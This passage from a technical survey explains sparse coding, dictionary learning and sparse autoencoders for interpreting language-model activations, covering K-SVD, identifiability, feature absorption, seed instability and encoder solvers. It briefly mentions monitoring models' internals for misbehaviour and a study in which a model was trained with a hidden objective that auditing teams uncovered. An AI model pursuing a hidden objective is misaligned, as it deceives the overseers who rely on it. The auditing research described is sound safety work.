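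This is good evidence that the small network computes with shared neurons. But the outputs are about a fifth too small, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim could not fully explain why the trained weights beat their hand-designed ones. The result shows that gradient descent can find such a code, but language models don't train on a fourth-power loss, so ordinary training may not find one.

### Is near-optimal geometry a sign of learning?

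The Welch bound limits how little the directions in a dictionary can overlap. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) shows that we can't conclude a network has learned an efficient code from how close its trained dictionary comes to this bound.

They use the mean-square form of the bound, $(n-d)/(d(n-1))$, and call it the floor. For each dictionary, they compute the smallest mean squared interference that linear readouts can achieve when each readout is scaled to respond with 1 to its own feature. They then divide this by the floor. The smallest possible interference for feature $i$ is $1/\ell_i - 1$, where $\ell_i$ is the leverage from the toy-model analysis. The leverages always add up to $d$, so the ratio measures only how unevenly they are spread across the features, and it is 1 exactly when they are all equal.

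Random directions have almost equal leverages. Seven random dictionaries, matched in size to real ones, had ratios between 1.0000 and 1.0005. A code can even reach the floor exactly and still be useless. For example, if a code consists of several copies of the same perpendicular axes, all its leverages are equal, but features with identical directions cannot be told apart.

Borobia and colleagues then measured 40 released matrices, 24 of them SAE dictionaries and 16 of them MLP output matrices from another model. All 40 were further from the floor than random directions of the same size, with ratios from 1.0055 to 1.2018. The layer affected the ratio much more than the number of atoms did. In Qwen3 8B, for instance, the ratio was 1.20 at layer 17 and 1.02 at the last layer, while widening a Pythia dictionary sixteenfold barely changed the ratio.

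The excess could have come from the way SAEs train, so a better control is an SAE trained with the same recipe on a model with random weights. One such pair exists, for the small model SmolLM2-135M. In all ten layers, the random model's SAE had a ratio between 1.0038 and 1.0065, closer to the floor than the trained model's SAE. This suggests that most of the unevenness reflects what the trained model represents. But this is only one pair of models, and the ratio also depends on atoms that never activate and so play no part in rebuilding the activations.

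A very large ratio is more informative than a small one. In small networks that Borobia and colleagues trained, squared error led to ratios between 18.6 and 32.3, while a fourth-power loss led to a ratio of 1.0002. No readout can recover a feature that the network hardly represents, so these results fit the finding that a network trained on squared error drops some features altogether.

Real dictionaries also fall outside the classical guarantees. The Pythia dictionaries allow 64 active atoms in 768 dimensions. Even the smallest has 4,096 atoms, and at that size the coherence guarantee covers at most 15 active atoms. Recovery may still succeed on most inputs, but the dictionary's geometry can't establish that it does, or that the atoms are the directions the model uses.

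## Sparse coding and dictionary learning: finding the features

Compressed sensing assumes the feature directions are known. Dictionary learning estimates the directions and the feature values together from a large sample of activation vectors, assuming that each vector can be rebuilt from a few atoms.

### Edges in photographs

The method comes from neuroscience. Many cells in the first visual area of the cortex respond to short edges at particular angles. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of Simple-Cell Receptive Field Properties*, asked whether sparsity could explain why. They cut small patches out of photographs of natural scenes and treated each patch as a vector $h_i$ of pixel values. They then looked for a dictionary $D$ and codes $z_i$ that give a low value of

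$$\sum_i \Big( \|h_i - D z_i\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j S(z_{ij}) \Big).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises non-zero coefficients using a function $S$, such as the absolute value, and $\lambda$ sets how much error is acceptable in exchange for a sparser code.

Choosing $D$ and the codes together is hard because they multiply each other, but either one is much easier to improve while the other stays fixed, so the algorithm alternates between them. It starts with random atoms, finds sparse codes for a batch of patches, adjusts the atoms slightly to reduce the remaining error, and repeats with new patches. It also has to control the length of the atoms. Otherwise it could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by doubling every atom and halving every coefficient.

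The atoms became short striped patterns, each with its own position, angle and width, much like the edges that the brain cells prefer. PCA of such patches gives waves that cross the whole patch, as expected from shift symmetry, since photographs have about the same statistics at every position. The sparsity penalty favors local stripes because a few of them can rebuild an edge that would take many waves.

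### K-SVD

K-SVD, which Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein published in 2006, follows the same alternation but replaces the penalty with a fixed limit of $k$ non-zero coefficients per vector. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *DB-KSVD*, describe the steps:

1. With the dictionary fixed, find a code with at most $k$ non-zero entries for each vector, usually with a greedy search.
2. Pick one atom, collect the vectors whose codes use it, and subtract what all the other atoms contribute to them.
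3. Replace the atom with the single direction that best fits these remainders, which is their leading singular vector, and update its coefficients.
4. Do the same for every other atom, then return to step 1.

Suppose two vectors use an atom, and their remainders are (3, 4) and (6, 8). Both remainders lie on the line through (0.6, 0.8), so that direction becomes the new atom. With coefficients 5 and 10, it reduces the error on both vectors to zero. Real remainders scatter around a line, and the leading singular vector gives the direction with the smallest total squared error.

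The updates take a lot of computation. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013) points out that K-SVD needs a singular value decomposition for every dictionary column. According to Valentin and colleagues, earlier implementations had handled only hundreds of dimensions and tens of thousands of samples, while a language model produces an activation vector with thousands of dimensions for every token it processes.

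### The sparse autoencoder as a shortcut

A sparse autoencoder keeps the objective and drops the search. A trained encoder computes the code in one pass, and gradient descent adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together to reduce

$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j| .$$

*Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes SAEs as a simple approximation of dictionary learning, adopted because methods like K-SVD did not scale to large language models. An SAE's encoder is less accurate than searching for the best sparse code for each vector, but an SAE can train on billions of tokens.

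The penalty on absolute values makes every active coefficient too small. If a vector is exactly $a$ times one atom of length 1, the loss for a coefficient $z$ on that atom is $(a-z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is lowest at $z = a - \lambda/2$. Newer designs avoid this by controlling the number of active atoms more directly. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest entries of the code and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more atoms than others. JumpReLU sets coefficients below a learned threshold to zero.

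Most of these designs allow only positive coefficients, so trained dictionaries often contain pairs of atoms that point in opposite directions. *AbsTopK* (2025) instead keeps the entries with the largest absolute values, positive or negative, so a single atom can represent both directions.

### From word senses to large models

Dictionary learning reached language models through word embeddings. Arora, Li and colleagues (2018) argued that the embedding of an ambiguous word such as "tie" is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for its senses, such as the garment and the drawn match. Sparse coding separated many of these senses, using a dictionary of about 2,000 atoms and representing each word with five of them. *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings* (2018) then applied K-SVD, also with 2,000 atoms, to the sentence vectors of a recurrent network.

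Human judges found sparse codes easier to understand. In the word intrusion test, people see several words that score highly on one dimension and one that doesn't, and try to pick out the intruder. Klindt and colleagues recount two early results. In the 2012 result, accuracy was 46% for components of a singular value decomposition and 92% for a sparse, non-negative code. In the 2015 result, it was 57% for raw embeddings and 71% for sparse ones.

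In 2023, Cunningham et al. and Bricken et al. applied SAEs to transformers. Bricken et al., in the Transformer Circuits Thread, studied a one-layer model and chose SAEs because so many neurons seemed polysemantic. A 2024 paper in the same series scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. Its largest dictionary had 34 million atoms, but about 65% of them were dead, meaning they never activated on a large sample of text. The model could list all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found atoms for only about 60% of them.

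Larger dictionaries have not produced a complete inventory of features. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team had mainly aimed to decompose models fully into interpretable components, but now gives priority to work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring a model's internal activity for misbehaviour.

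### When the data determine the dictionary

If the activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, a method can recover those directions at best up to order and scale. Reordering the directions along with their coefficients leaves the activations unchanged, as does doubling a direction while halving its coefficients. Without sparsity, even this recovery is impossible, because a dictionary $D$ and coefficients $z$ satisfy $Dz = (DB)(B^{-1}z)$ for every invertible matrix $B$, so infinitely many dictionaries fit equally well.

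Sparsity helps because it restricts where the vectors can lie. In a three-dimensional activation space where every input uses two atoms, each vector lies on the plane through some pair of atoms, and with enough samples we can identify these planes. The "cat" atom lies along the line where the cat-and-black plane meets the cat-and-asleep plane. But if "cat" and "fur" appear only together, every vector that uses them lies on a single plane, and the data don't determine which two directions within it are the atoms.

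Recovery therefore requires sparse codes, varied combinations of atoms, and atoms that are not too similar. It also takes a lot of data. Valentin and colleagues cite a lower bound, under Gaussian assumptions, on the number of samples that grows with the square of the number of atoms, so a dictionary four times as large would need about sixteen times as many samples.

Klindt and colleagues start one step earlier, with the network. They assume that a sparse set of underlying variables produces the data, that the map from these variables to the activations is invertible, and that the training task requires all of the variables. The map must then be linear for networks trained on classification, and compressed sensing can recover the variables up to order. They concede that the idea of a true set of variables behind the data is somewhat controversial. The third assumption is also strong for language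 models, which can discard anything that doesn't help predict text.

No one has a list of a language model's true features, so *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) uses a weaker standard that is easier to test. Two SAEs trained separately on the same distribution should agree, up to order and sign, on both the atoms and the codes. The paper proves that agreement on the atoms doesn't guarantee agreement on the codes, because some dictionaries allow a second, equally accurate encoder that activates different atoms.

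A small dictionary shows how. Let the atoms in a plane be the two axes, $e_1$ and $e_2$, and the two diagonals, $u = (e_1+e_2)/\sqrt2$ and $v = (e_1-e_2)/\sqrt2$. With two atoms per vector and positive coefficients, the vector (3, 1) has four exact codes:

$$3e_1 + e_2 \;=\; 2e_1 + \sqrt2\,u \;=\; 2\sqrt2\,u + \sqrt2\,v \;=\; 4e_2 + 3\sqrt2\,v .$$

A penalty on the sum of the coefficients would select the second code, but all four are equally good under a TopK limit. Two encoders that share this dictionary can therefore find different features in the same input.

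Nelson and colleagues prove that the codes are nearly unique if the dictionary roughly preserves lengths for the combinations of atoms that occur in the data. Researchers can measure this restricted isometry property in a trained SAE, unlike the classical one. The theorem also requires varied combinations, which rules out the cat-and-fur case. Their modified SAEs were more stable and had lower reconstruction error than standard TopK SAEs.

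### Dead atoms and merged features

Training can fail to find a good dictionary even when one exists. *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two features, two atoms, and a limit of one active atom per input. Suppose the feature directions $w_1$ and $w_2$ are perpendicular and of length 1, and the encoder initially gives the first atom the higher score for both features. The second atom is then dead, so training has no error signal to improve it. If both features are equally common and strong, the first atom does best by pointing halfway between them, which reconstructs each feature as $\tfrac12(w_1+w_2)$ and leaves half of its squared length unexplained.

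A dictionary with one atom per feature would have no error, but gradient descent can't reach it by small steps because the second atom would have to activate on an input in place of the first one. Tang and colleagues prove that such spurious minima exist much more generally, for patterns of merged features that some encoder can produce. This helps explain why practitioners restart dead atoms during training.

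The theory assumes that features are linear, non-negative and so rare that two almost never occur together. In that limit, an SAE is optimal to leading order if and only if it perfectly reconstructs each feature on its own. If only one atom can be active per input, the dictionary must therefore contain every feature direction. A ReLU SAE without a sparsity penalty can meet the condition without learning the features, because a dictionary of the coordinate axes and their opposites reconstructs any vector exactly, whatever the features are.

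If poor minima were the main problem with SAEs, a very different algorithm should do much better. Valentin and colleagues tested this by speeding up K-SVD to handle millions of samples, cutting its running time from weeks to minutes. They compared its dictionaries with those of SAEs on text embeddings from Gemma 2 2B, using six measures from SAEBench, a standard benchmark. K-SVD was competitive, and the results were similar for Pythia-160M and two image models. They conclude that SAEs already find strong solutions to the dictionary learning problem. But both methods look for sparse codes with low reconstruction error, so a flaw in that goal could affect both.

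### When the sparsest code is the wrong one

The sparse coding objective can favor the wrong dictionary when one feature implies another. Let $p$ and $c$ be perpendicular unit vectors for the features "starts with S" and "is the word 'short'". The word "short" then has the vector $p + c$, and other words starting with S have the vector $p$. The correct dictionary, $p$ and $c$, needs two coefficients of 1 for "short", so the penalty is 2. A dictionary of $p$ and $(p+c)/\sqrt2$ is the same size and just as accurate, but it needs only one coefficient, $\sqrt2$, so the penalty is about 1.41.

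The objective therefore favours the second dictionary, in which the "starts with S" atom doesn't fire on "short". Chanin and colleagues (2025), in *A is for Absorption*, found this pattern in SAEs trained on language models and named it feature absorption. (Tang and colleagues use "absorption" for a different failure, in which one atom responds to several features.) A better optimiser wouldn't remove feature absorption, because it lowers the loss. Absorption would also mislead anyone who used the atom as a detector, since the atom would fire on most words that start with S but miss a few for no visible reason.

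A related problem is feature splitting, in which one atom for a broad topic splits into several for narrower topics as the dictionary grows. There is no obvious size at which to stop. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask et al., 2025) trained a second SAE on the atoms of the first. The second SAE broke an "Einstein" atom into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The size of the dictionary determines which of these counts as the feature.

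*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) suggests choosing the dictionary that gives the shortest total description of the activations. For an SAE with 73,728 atoms, 160 of them active on each token, identifying the active atoms takes about 1,640 bits, and storing their coefficients at 8 bits each takes another 1,280. Doubling the dictionary adds about one bit for each active atom, so it shortens the description only if it removes at least nine of the 160. This gives a reason to stop splitting features at some point, but it doesn't prevent absorption, because absorption shortens the description.

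Curves cause a further difficulty because they have no natural atoms. Suppose a feature lies on a circle, as the weekdays roughly do. An SAE that can use only one atom per input needs 63 evenly spaced atoms to keep the error within 5% of the radius. If it can use two at once, three atoms spaced 120° apart are enough to rebuild every point exactly. The number of atoms therefore depends more on the sparsity setting than on the circle. Either set works equally well when rotated by any angle, so nothing makes separate training runs learn the same atoms. A circle lacks the fixed starting point that may have kept Haiku's character-count features consistent across dictionaries.

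In practice, different training runs often learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed that sets an SAE's initial weights. For dictionaries of 131,000 atoms trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features appeared in both runs. TopK SAEs were less stable than ReLU SAEs with the older penalty. Others, including Song and colleagues (2025), argue that TopK dictionaries can be stable, based on the similarity of matched atoms. But Nelson and colleagues show that the codes may differ even when the dictionaries are stable.

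### Dictionaries held near random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, switched on about 20 of them per sample, and trained four types of SAE with the correct number of atoms and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features (BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200).

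They then made some features far rarer than others, as in real text. All four types explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. This may be because, in the theory of Tang and colleagues, a feature's weight in the loss is the probability that it occurs multiplied by its average squared value. A topic that appears once in a million tokens therefore gets one ten-thousandth the weight of an equally strong topic that appears once in a hundred. Dictionary learning needs a topic to appear often, though not to repeat along an axis.

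This test is demanding because, with 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, the classical coherence guarantee covers at most five active features, far fewer than the 20 used here. The directions were still learnable, since TopK succeeded when the features were equally common.

The true features of real activations are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose training they deliberately restricted. They used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 atoms. One version fixed every atom at a random direction, another fixed the encoder's directions, and a third let each atom move only within 37° of its random starting point (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). The table gives the share of variance explained by JumpReLU SAEs and the scores of BatchTopK SAEs on an editing test. In that test, changing the code for "Paris" should change the country the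 model assigns to it without affecting other facts.

| Version | Variance explained | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Atoms within 37° of random | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Atoms fixed at random | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The restricted atoms were also nearly as easy to describe as fully trained ones. Given a short description of a restricted atom, a language model was 88% accurate at telling which passages activated it, compared with 90% for fully trained atoms. In tests that used a single atom to identify a concept such as a profession or a language, even a dictionary of fixed random atoms could match the trained one. Among tens of thousands of atoms, some atom will correlate with almost any concept.

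The most striking comparisons use the version with the 37° limit, which is less random than it sounds. An atom at that limit can have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its starting point. Two unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so training had plenty of room to adjust the atoms' directions. The versions with truly fixed parts were clearly worse at reconstruction and editing. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a critique of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs. The critique is convincing, since a high score on these tests can't establish that an SAE has found a model's features.

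### What dictionaries have been good for

SAEs have worked best when researchers didn't know what to look for. Engels and colleagues came across the weekday and month circles this way, and Gurnee and colleagues learned to sort Haiku's activations by character count. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and SAEs were among their tools. In each case, the dictionary only had to suggest a hypothesis that researchers could test with other evidence, so it could be useful even if it was incomplete or different on every run.

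The case for dictionary learning is weaker when the concept is known and labelled examples exist, because a linear probe can be trained to detect the concept directly. Korznikov and colleagues list several studies in which SAEs did worse than simpler methods on practical tasks. Detecting a known danger also requires an atom that activates across its whole topic, and absorption makes it likely that the atom will fail to activate on part of it.

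### Using the network's own neurons

Researchers turned to learned dictionaries because they believed individual neurons were hopeless to interpret. Cammarata recalls that the median neuron in Bricken's one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Cammarata now argues that the field misread its most famous examples, including the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that both contain. In another example, a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later, but Cammarata finds that no later neuron reads that combination back.

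Cammarata's alternative to superposition is that neurons grow offshoots during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it an arbitrary mixture. The two accounts also differ on what happens when a model has few neurons. Superposition predicts that unrelated features will share them. Cammarata trained image models across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car.

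In the same news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University calls the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objects that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Hilton could be right even if individual neurons are legible, since knowing what each one responds to is a long way from knowing what millions of them do together.

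Other groups have supplied more systematic evidence. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, and that the many neurons involved in recalling a fact mostly represent related concepts. They also found in practical tests that neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods, but are usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Arora and colleagues needed only about 100 neurons to control whether a model makes verbs agree with their subjects.

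Tigges and colleagues wrote a description of each neuron and used it to predict whether the neuron would activate on a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text. This is weak evidence by itself, because nearly random SAE atoms scored 88% on a similar test. In a stronger test, they simulated the neuron by replacing its strong activations with values predicted token by token from the description. This recovered 73% of the restorable damage caused by switching the neuron off. They concede that some neurons are polysemantic.

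The neurons' output vectors are themselves an overcomplete dictionary, so none of this removes overcompleteness. The advantage is that the network itself computes and uses the coefficients, so there is no encoder to train and no seed to vary. A learned dictionary is justified only if it adds something to what the neurons already provide.

It may do so where there are very many neurons, as in large models, or none. inneratom-ai also found that in two models that route each token to specialised blocks of neurons, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the routing. Attention layers have no neurons of this kind. Several attention heads build Haiku's character-count curve. A list of MLP neurons would omit this construction, but a dictionary trained on the residual stream can pick it up.

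### Compression and computation

SAEs and K-SVD learn from activation vectors alone, so their dictionaries don't depend on how later layers use those vectors. Suppose two networks are identical up to layer 10 and differ afterwards. A neuron in layer 11 of the first network reads the direction $w_1$, and its counterpart in the second reads $w_1 + w_2$. The layer 10 activations are the same in both networks, so an SAE trained on them produces the same dictionary, with the same error and sparsity. Because the two networks compute with different variables, that dictionary can't list the correct variables for both.

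Absorption shows the same gap inside one network. The "starts with S" atom is inactive on the word "short", yet a later neuron that takes the inner product with $p$ still receives the full value of 1. The network can use the variable on every word that starts with S, but the dictionary omits it on "short" because this uses one fewer coefficient.

One response is to train a transcoder, which predicts a layer's output from its input through a sparse code, so its atoms have to account for what the layer does as well as what it receives. But training still trades off error against sparsity, and a transcoder can produce the right output through a different computation from the layer's. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale, from presence in the activations to an explanation of the network's computation. They place a successful probe near the bottom and require an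 intervention that measurably changes behaviour for claims near the top.

The editing scores of the nearly random dictionaries show that interventions need a baseline too. The account of Haiku's line breaks is more persuasive because the "@@" test changed only the input text and involved no dictionary atoms.

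## Sparse inference: reading off which features are active

Even with a perfect dictionary, a researcher has to work out which few atoms are active in each activation vector, and how strongly. An SAE learns its dictionary and encoder together. In a 2024 progress update by Conmy, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Lewis Smith instead treats finding the code (the active atoms and their strengths) as a separate problem, which any solver can be used for once the dictionary is fixed. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) points out that a wrong code gives a wrong account of the active features, even when the reconstruction is accurate.

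Finding the best code is hard because there are so many combinations of atoms to try. With a dictionary of 16,384, there are more than $10^{180}$ ways to choose 64 atoms. No known method always finds the best choice quickly, so practical solvers approximate it.

### Classical solvers

Iterative thresholding looks for the code that minimises $\tfrac12\|h-Dz\|^2 + \lambda\sum_j |z_j|$. If coefficients can't be negative, it starts from $z=0$ and repeats one update:

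$$z \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}\big(z + \eta D^\top(h-Dz) - \eta\lambda\big).$$

The vector $h-Dz$ is the residual, the part of $h$ that the current code doesn't reconstruct. Multiplying it by $D^\top$ compares it with every atom, and the coefficients of matching atoms rise. The update then lowers every coefficient by $\eta\lambda$ and sets negative ones to zero. If the step size $\eta$ is small enough, the code converges to a minimum. This algorithm is ISTA, and FISTA is a faster version with momentum.

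Matching pursuit, which Mallat and Zhang published in 1993, adds one atom at a time:

1. Take the inner product of the residual with every atom. (At the start, the residual is $h$ itself.)
2. Pick the atom with the largest inner product, and use that number as its coefficient.
3. Subtract the atom times its coefficient from the residual, and repeat until the code has as many atoms as allowed.

Matching pursuit doesn't revise a coefficient when it picks a different atom later, which causes errors if the two atoms overlap. Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) fixes this by using least squares to refit the coefficients of all the chosen atoms after each pick.

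### An example with three atoms

Let the atoms be $a_1=(1,0)$, $a_2=(0.8,0.6)$ and $a_3=(0,1)$, and suppose only the first feature is active, with strength 5. Then $h=(5,0)$, and its inner products with the atoms are 5, 4 and 0. A one-pass readout that applies ReLU to these numbers wrongly marks the second feature as active. Matching pursuit picks $a_1$ and subtracts $5a_1$ from $h$. This leaves a residual of zero, so the second atom's score drops from 4 to 0.

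A threshold above 4 would silence the second atom on this input, but also whenever the second feature really was active with strength 4 or less. Changing the encoder weights can't fix this either. Because $a_2 = 0.8a_1 + 0.6a_3$, any linear readout that is zero or negative on both $a_1$ and $a_3$ is also zero or negative on $a_2$.

Iterative thresholding finds the active feature more slowly. With $\eta=0.5$ and $\lambda=0.2$, the first update gives the coefficients 2.4, 1.9 and 0. The second coefficient reaches zero on the thirtieth update, and the first settles at 4.8 instead of 5 because of the penalty.

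The solvers can also pick the wrong features. If the first and third features are both active with strength 1, then $h=(1,1)$ and the inner products are 1, 1.4 and 1. Matching pursuit picks $a_2$, then adds 0.16 of $a_3$, leaving an error of 0.12. OMP picks the same two atoms but refits their coefficients to 1.25 and 0.25, which rebuilds $h$ exactly. Neither finds the original pair. The penalty on coefficients is also lower for the wrong pair, whose coefficients add up to 1.5 instead of 2. Both pairs rebuild $h$ exactly, so a better solver can't tell which is right, as in the earlier example of a vector with four exact codes.

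### An SAE encoder as a single step

Starting from zero, the first update of iterative thresholding is

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(\eta D^\top h - \eta\lambda),$$

which is an SAE encoder with weights $W=\eta D^\top$ and bias $-\eta\lambda$. An SAE learns $W$ and the bias freely, so it can do better than this first step, but it never computes a residual and has no chance to correct itself.

LISTA, which Gregor and LeCun proposed in 2010, lies between the two. It turns a fixed number of updates into the layers of a small network and trains their weights so that a few steps give nearly the same result as many. Researchers call this unrolling the solver.

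### The amortisation gap

Amortisation means training one fixed function to produce all the codes instead of searching for each one separately. The amortisation gap is the accuracy lost by doing this. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that an SAE must have this gap. Their theorem assumes $n$ features in $d<n$ dimensions, with up to $k\ge2$ active at once, under conditions where compressed sensing can recover every code.

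The proof is about rank. Let $G=WD$, so that $G_{ij}$ is the encoder's response at output $i$ to feature $j$. Suppose that features $i$ and $j$ are active, with positive values $x_i$ and $x_j$. Before the ReLU, output $i$ is

$$G_{ii}x_i + G_{ij}x_j .$$

This has to equal $x_i$ whatever $x_j$ is, so $G_{ii}=1$ and $G_{ij}=0$. The same holds for every pair, so $G$ must be the $n\times n$ identity matrix, which has rank $n$. But $G$ maps through a space of only $d$ dimensions, so its rank is at most $d$. ReLU doesn't help because it leaves positive numbers unchanged. A TopK encoder has the same problem, since it doesn't change the entries it keeps.

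The argument fails if only one feature can be active at a time, because ReLU can then remove all the interference, as it does for three directions 120° apart.

The theorem requires exact values on every allowed input. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge earlier results in which one-pass encoders succeed on most inputs drawn from a suitable distribution. The width bounds of Garg and colleagues also show that a linear readout can be accurate to within a small error on every input if the layer is wide enough. The theorem therefore proves that a gap exists, but not that it is large.

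To measure the gap, O'Neill and colleagues generated data from 16 features in 8 dimensions, with 3 active at a time. They scored each method by the average correlation between true and recovered codes. When they trained encoders directly on the true codes, an MLP with a wide hidden layer scored about 0.1 higher than an SAE encoder. When they supplied only the true dictionary, MLPs scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE, and optimising each code separately did best. When the methods had to learn both the codes and the dictionary, sparse coding beat the others by over 10% on the codes, and both sparse coding and the MLPs beat the SAE by about 10% on the dictionary. With 1,000 features in 200 dimensions, the advantage of the MLP trained on the true codes grew slightly.

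Sparse coding's lead may be partly due to the ReLU encoder, which can't output negative numbers. The true values came from a normal distribution, so about half were negative. The comparison between the SAE and the MLP doesn't have this problem if both end in the same non-linear function.

O'Neill and colleagues then trained three methods on layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, with 16,896 atoms in 768 dimensions. They scored interpretability by having GPT-4o describe an atom from the tokens that activated it most, then having a second copy use the description to predict which new examples would activate it. The F1 score combines the share of the second copy's positive predictions that were right with the share of activating examples it found.

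| Encoder | Error | Active atoms | Dead atoms | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| MLP | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Iterative, 100 steps | 0.070 | 18.6 | none | about 0.6 |

The MLP's features were clearly the most interpretable, which counts against the common worry that a more powerful encoder finds less natural features. But the MLP, like the SAE's encoder, computes its codes in one pass. The method that searched for codes did no better than the SAE on interpretability, though it used about half as many atoms. O'Neill and colleagues suspect they trained the search method poorly.

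### Matching pursuit as an encoder

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) replaces the SAE's encoder with matching pursuit. The resulting MP-SAE has no separate encoder weights. It runs a fixed number of matching-pursuit steps using the dictionary itself, and training adjusts the dictionary by backpropagating the reconstruction error through all the steps.

After each step, the residual is perpendicular to the atom just chosen. If the atom $a$ has length 1 and the old residual is $r$, then

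$$a^\top\big(r-(a^\top r)\,a\big) = a^\top r - a^\top r = 0 .$$

The next atom therefore has to capture something the last one couldn't. The residual can still overlap with atoms chosen earlier, although Costa and colleagues found that this overlap was usually small in trained models.

Costa and colleagues designed the MP-SAE for hierarchies of concepts. Earlier work had found that language models tend to represent subtypes in directions perpendicular to that of their broader concept, while the subtypes can overlap with each other. Costa and colleagues built artificial data with 11 parent concepts, 3 of which had 3 children each. When the children overlapped little, ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs showed absorption, with the atoms for children tilting towards their parent. A Matryoshka SAE, which must also reconstruct its input using only the first part of its dictionary, kept the levels separate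 but pushed siblings' directions apart. The MP-SAE recovered both the separation between levels and the overlap between siblings. When siblings overlapped strongly, it also failed, losing the relationships between siblings before those between levels.

In four image models, including CLIP and DINOv2, the MP-SAE explained more variance than standard SAEs with the same number of active atoms. Its atoms overlapped more overall, but those it chose for any one input overlapped less. It also handled a change in the number of steps after training, since each extra step can only reduce the error or leave it unchanged. A TopK SAE, by contrast, can get worse when it uses more atoms than it did in training. A companion paper, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), found that on images of handwritten digits, the first atoms chosen tended to resemble whole digits and later ones added pen strokes.

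CLIP puts images and their captions in one activation space. Standard SAEs trained on it mostly learned atoms that respond only to images or only to text, while the MP-SAE learned many more that respond to both. Costa and colleagues suggest that the MP-SAE's first steps remove what is specific to images or text and leave the shared content. However, the scores behind this result measure only how strongly an atom responds to each kind of input, so an atom could score as shared while responding to dogs in pictures and to something else in captions.

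Costa and colleagues present the MP-SAE as a tool for hierarchical structure and warn that it may suit other structures badly. A continuous quantity is one example. In the earlier case of six atoms spaced 60° apart on a circle, suppose the point is at 20°. The thresholded one-pass readout activates the atoms on either side of it, at 0° and 60°. Matching pursuit picks the atom at 0°, which leaves a residual pointing towards 90°. The atoms at 60° and 120° match this residual equally well, so the solver may activate an atom 100° away from the true value. For a character count, this would activate a feature for a quite different part of the line.

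### Replacing the encoder after training

A less drastic option is to train an ordinary SAE, discard the encoder, and run a solver on the finished dictionary. Lewis Smith did this with gradient pursuit, a variant of OMP whose refit takes less computation. After each pick, it moves the chosen coefficients one step along the gradient, with the step size that reduces the error most, instead of solving the least-squares problem. This needs only matrix multiplications, which suit the chips that run neural networks.

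On a one-layer language model, gradient pursuit preserved the model's predictions better than the original encoders did with the same number of active atoms. It also did better than keeping the encoder's choice of atoms and refitting their coefficients, so it was choosing better atoms for reconstruction. It did very badly with a random dictionary. The best dictionary came from an SAE trained with 99 active atoms, even when the solver could use far fewer. With 20 active atoms, that dictionary gave better results than one trained for about that number. A dictionary can therefore be better than the codes its own encoder produces.

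For the feature that Smith plotted, the solver and encoder agreed closely when the feature was strongly active and hardly at all when it was weakly active. A manual check of a few features found no obvious difference in interpretability. It is still unclear whether the extra accuracy comes from real but weak features or from atoms that happen to reduce the error.

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) combines OMP with a dictionary that has far fewer learned values. Each atom of an Expander SAE has non-zero entries at only a few fixed, randomly chosen coordinates. The name comes from expander graphs, in which any small set of atoms touches many different coordinates, which keeps their combinations distinguishable. For one layer of Qwen2.5-3B, with 16,384 atoms in 2,048 dimensions, using seven non-zero entries per atom cut the number of learned dictionary values from 33.6 million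 to 115,000.

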